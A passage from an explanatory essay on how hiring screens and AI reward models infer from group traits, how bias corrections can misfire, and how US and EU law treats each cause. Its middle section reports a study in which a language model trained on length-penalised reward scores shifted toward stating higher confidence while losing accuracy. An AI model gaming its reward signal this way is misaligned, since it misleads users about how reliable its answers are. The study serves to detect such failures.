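For example, suppose an employer takes off 10 points for a criminal record and believes that 50% of black applicants and 10% of white applicants have one. When the application form includes a question about records, applicants without one lose no points. Without the question, the employer takes 5 points off every black applicant and 1 point off every white applicant, which creates a 4-point gap. If the true shares were 20% and 10%, accurate guesses would create a gap of only 1 point.

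The same could happen if a company tried to make its hiring screen fairer by deleting test scores or work history from applications but left the names in. With less evidence about each person, the screen might put more weight on the group that person's name suggests.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

Suppose the five-point gap is an accurate inference, but the company mistakes it for prejudice and adds five points to every score in Robinson's group. The screen now overrates that group by five points on average, and its average squared error for the group rises from 50 to 75. If the company later collects nine work samples, the uncorrected gap shrinks to one point, and still adding five points puts Robinson four points ahead of an equally qualified Olson.

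The company makes the opposite mistake if it treats a taste as an inference. It then pays for work samples, and Robinson is still five points behind. If the company mistakes a false belief for a true one, it may decide that the gap is justified and do nothing.

For reward models, the best-documented harms come from treating a preference for length as pure prejudice. Bu and colleagues found that suppressing this preference more than doubled the error rate on pairs they classed as length-sensitive. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), Lamparth and colleagues survey 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning. They count this result among five cases in which a correction lowered the true quality of the output in at least one setting.

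They also warn that a correction can push a model from one marker to another that correlates with it. The formality example shows why a retrained model might do this. Suppose confidence is a third clue, as noisy as formality and with separate noise. The best weights are then 3/8 on content, 1/8 on formality and 1/8 on confidence. If the developer forbids the use of formality, the best weight on confidence rises to 1/7. Confidence is as noisy as before, but it deserves more weight when there are fewer other clues.

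A language model trained against the corrected scores can make a similar switch, because training reinforces whatever still raises the score. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for length. They tested three penalty sizes, with four runs for each.

| Result | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
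| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence that the model stated | 80% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but it also made the model less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had left accuracy and confidence about where they started. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and which reward models tend to score lower.

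The evidence that the model lost accuracy is clearer than the evidence that it switched to sounding confident. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 of those came from more wrong answers. A measure of agreement with users showed no clear change. The researchers didn't measure whether the model relied more on sounding confident, and a penalty on length might hurt trivia answers in some other way. They also tested only one model, with one reward model and one training dataset.

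A developer could easily miss this kind of damage. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifted the bias or overshot. Their proof keeps the test responses, the reward model and the correction the same and changes only the language model trained on the reward model's scores, yet the outcomes range from success to harm.

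They also found that a published correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole set of responses. But when a reward model chose among 64 answers to the same question, its scores depended on length slightly more than before, on average. The correlation across the whole set had combined questions that needed answers of different lengths. With one reward model, the accuracy of the chosen answers to math problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after the correction.

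Lamparth and colleagues recommend training at least two different language models on the corrected scores, or using the scores to choose among the models' answers, and then checking length, confidence and agreement with users as well as correctness. None of the 30 works they surveyed reported enough to show that it had cleanly removed a bias. The reweighting by Wang and colleagues had the side effect of collapsing performance on one of RM-Bench's safety categories, which contains requests that a model should answer. They traced most of the loss to a small class of training pairs.

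### When accurate inference is still objectionable

The argument for allowing accurate inference is that it makes fewer mistakes. In the example, hiding the group raises the average squared error by 11%, from 50 to 55.6. The company then hires more people who can't do the job well and rejects more who can. Some of the people it wrongly rejects will belong to Robinson's group. The rule that doesn't use names also underrates Olson's group by 2.2 points on average and overrates Robinson's by the same amount, so Olson's group could complain that the policy disadvantages it.

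The fairness argument is about how individuals are treated. Even the accurate screen rates people in Robinson's group five points below equally skilled people in Olson's. Robinson loses those points because of how other people perform, and nothing on her résumé can remove the whole penalty. The screen without access to names gives equally skilled people in both groups the same average score.

One reply is that every prediction from imperfect evidence judges a person by others who share some trait. Favoring applicants with a degree from a well-known college also means judging them by how other graduates have done. Opponents of racial inference therefore have to explain why race is different from a degree. People don't choose their race, and the same group may face small penalties at school, at the bank and at work that add up over a lifetime. The group averages may also result from earlier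 discrimination, as in Arrow's model. If many employers use the same screen, a person can't escape the inference by applying somewhere else.

The efficiency argument is also weaker over time than it looks in a single round of hiring, because a ban on using group membership can encourage the group's members to invest in skills, as in some of the models that Fang and Moro survey. And the two arguments barely conflict when evidence about individuals is good. With nine work samples, the company loses 2% in accuracy by ignoring the group, which hardly seems enough to outweigh Robinson's complaint.

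### How the law treats each cause

American employment law is mostly consistent with the fairness argument. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to refuse to hire someone "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Under a 1991 amendment, an employer breaks the law if one of these was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed to the decision. The text has no exception for employers who feel no hostility.

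The Supreme Court dealt with accurate inference in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The employer required women to pay more than men into a pension plan because women live longer on average. The Court held that the policy was illegal even though the generalization was true, because many individual women don't live longer than the average man. A mistaken generalization is no easier to defend. Federal guidelines on sex discrimination also reject customers' preferences as a justification, apart from narrow cases such as casting an actress, so the employer in Becker's example couldn't use the car buyers' preferences as a defense.

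The cause matters more in cases of *disparate impact*, where a screen doesn't use race or sex but still rejects one group more often. Under Title VII, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if it can, it may still lose if it refuses to adopt an equally useful alternative with less impact. A screen that relied on a spurious feature would have trouble passing this test, while one that measured real skills might pass. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it can't repeal Title VII.

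Title VII also limits the fixes. It forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race or sex, so a company apparently can't add five points to Robinson's score, even to cancel a penalty it believes is unjustified. Hiding the marker and collecting better evidence from everybody are safer.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

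The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require data on job performance, so an audit can reveal a gap without giving evidence of whether a taste, a true belief or a false belief caused it.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, take steps to prevent and reduce them, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems. The EU's existing equality laws already forbid discrimination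 in hiring, whether or not an employer uses AI.
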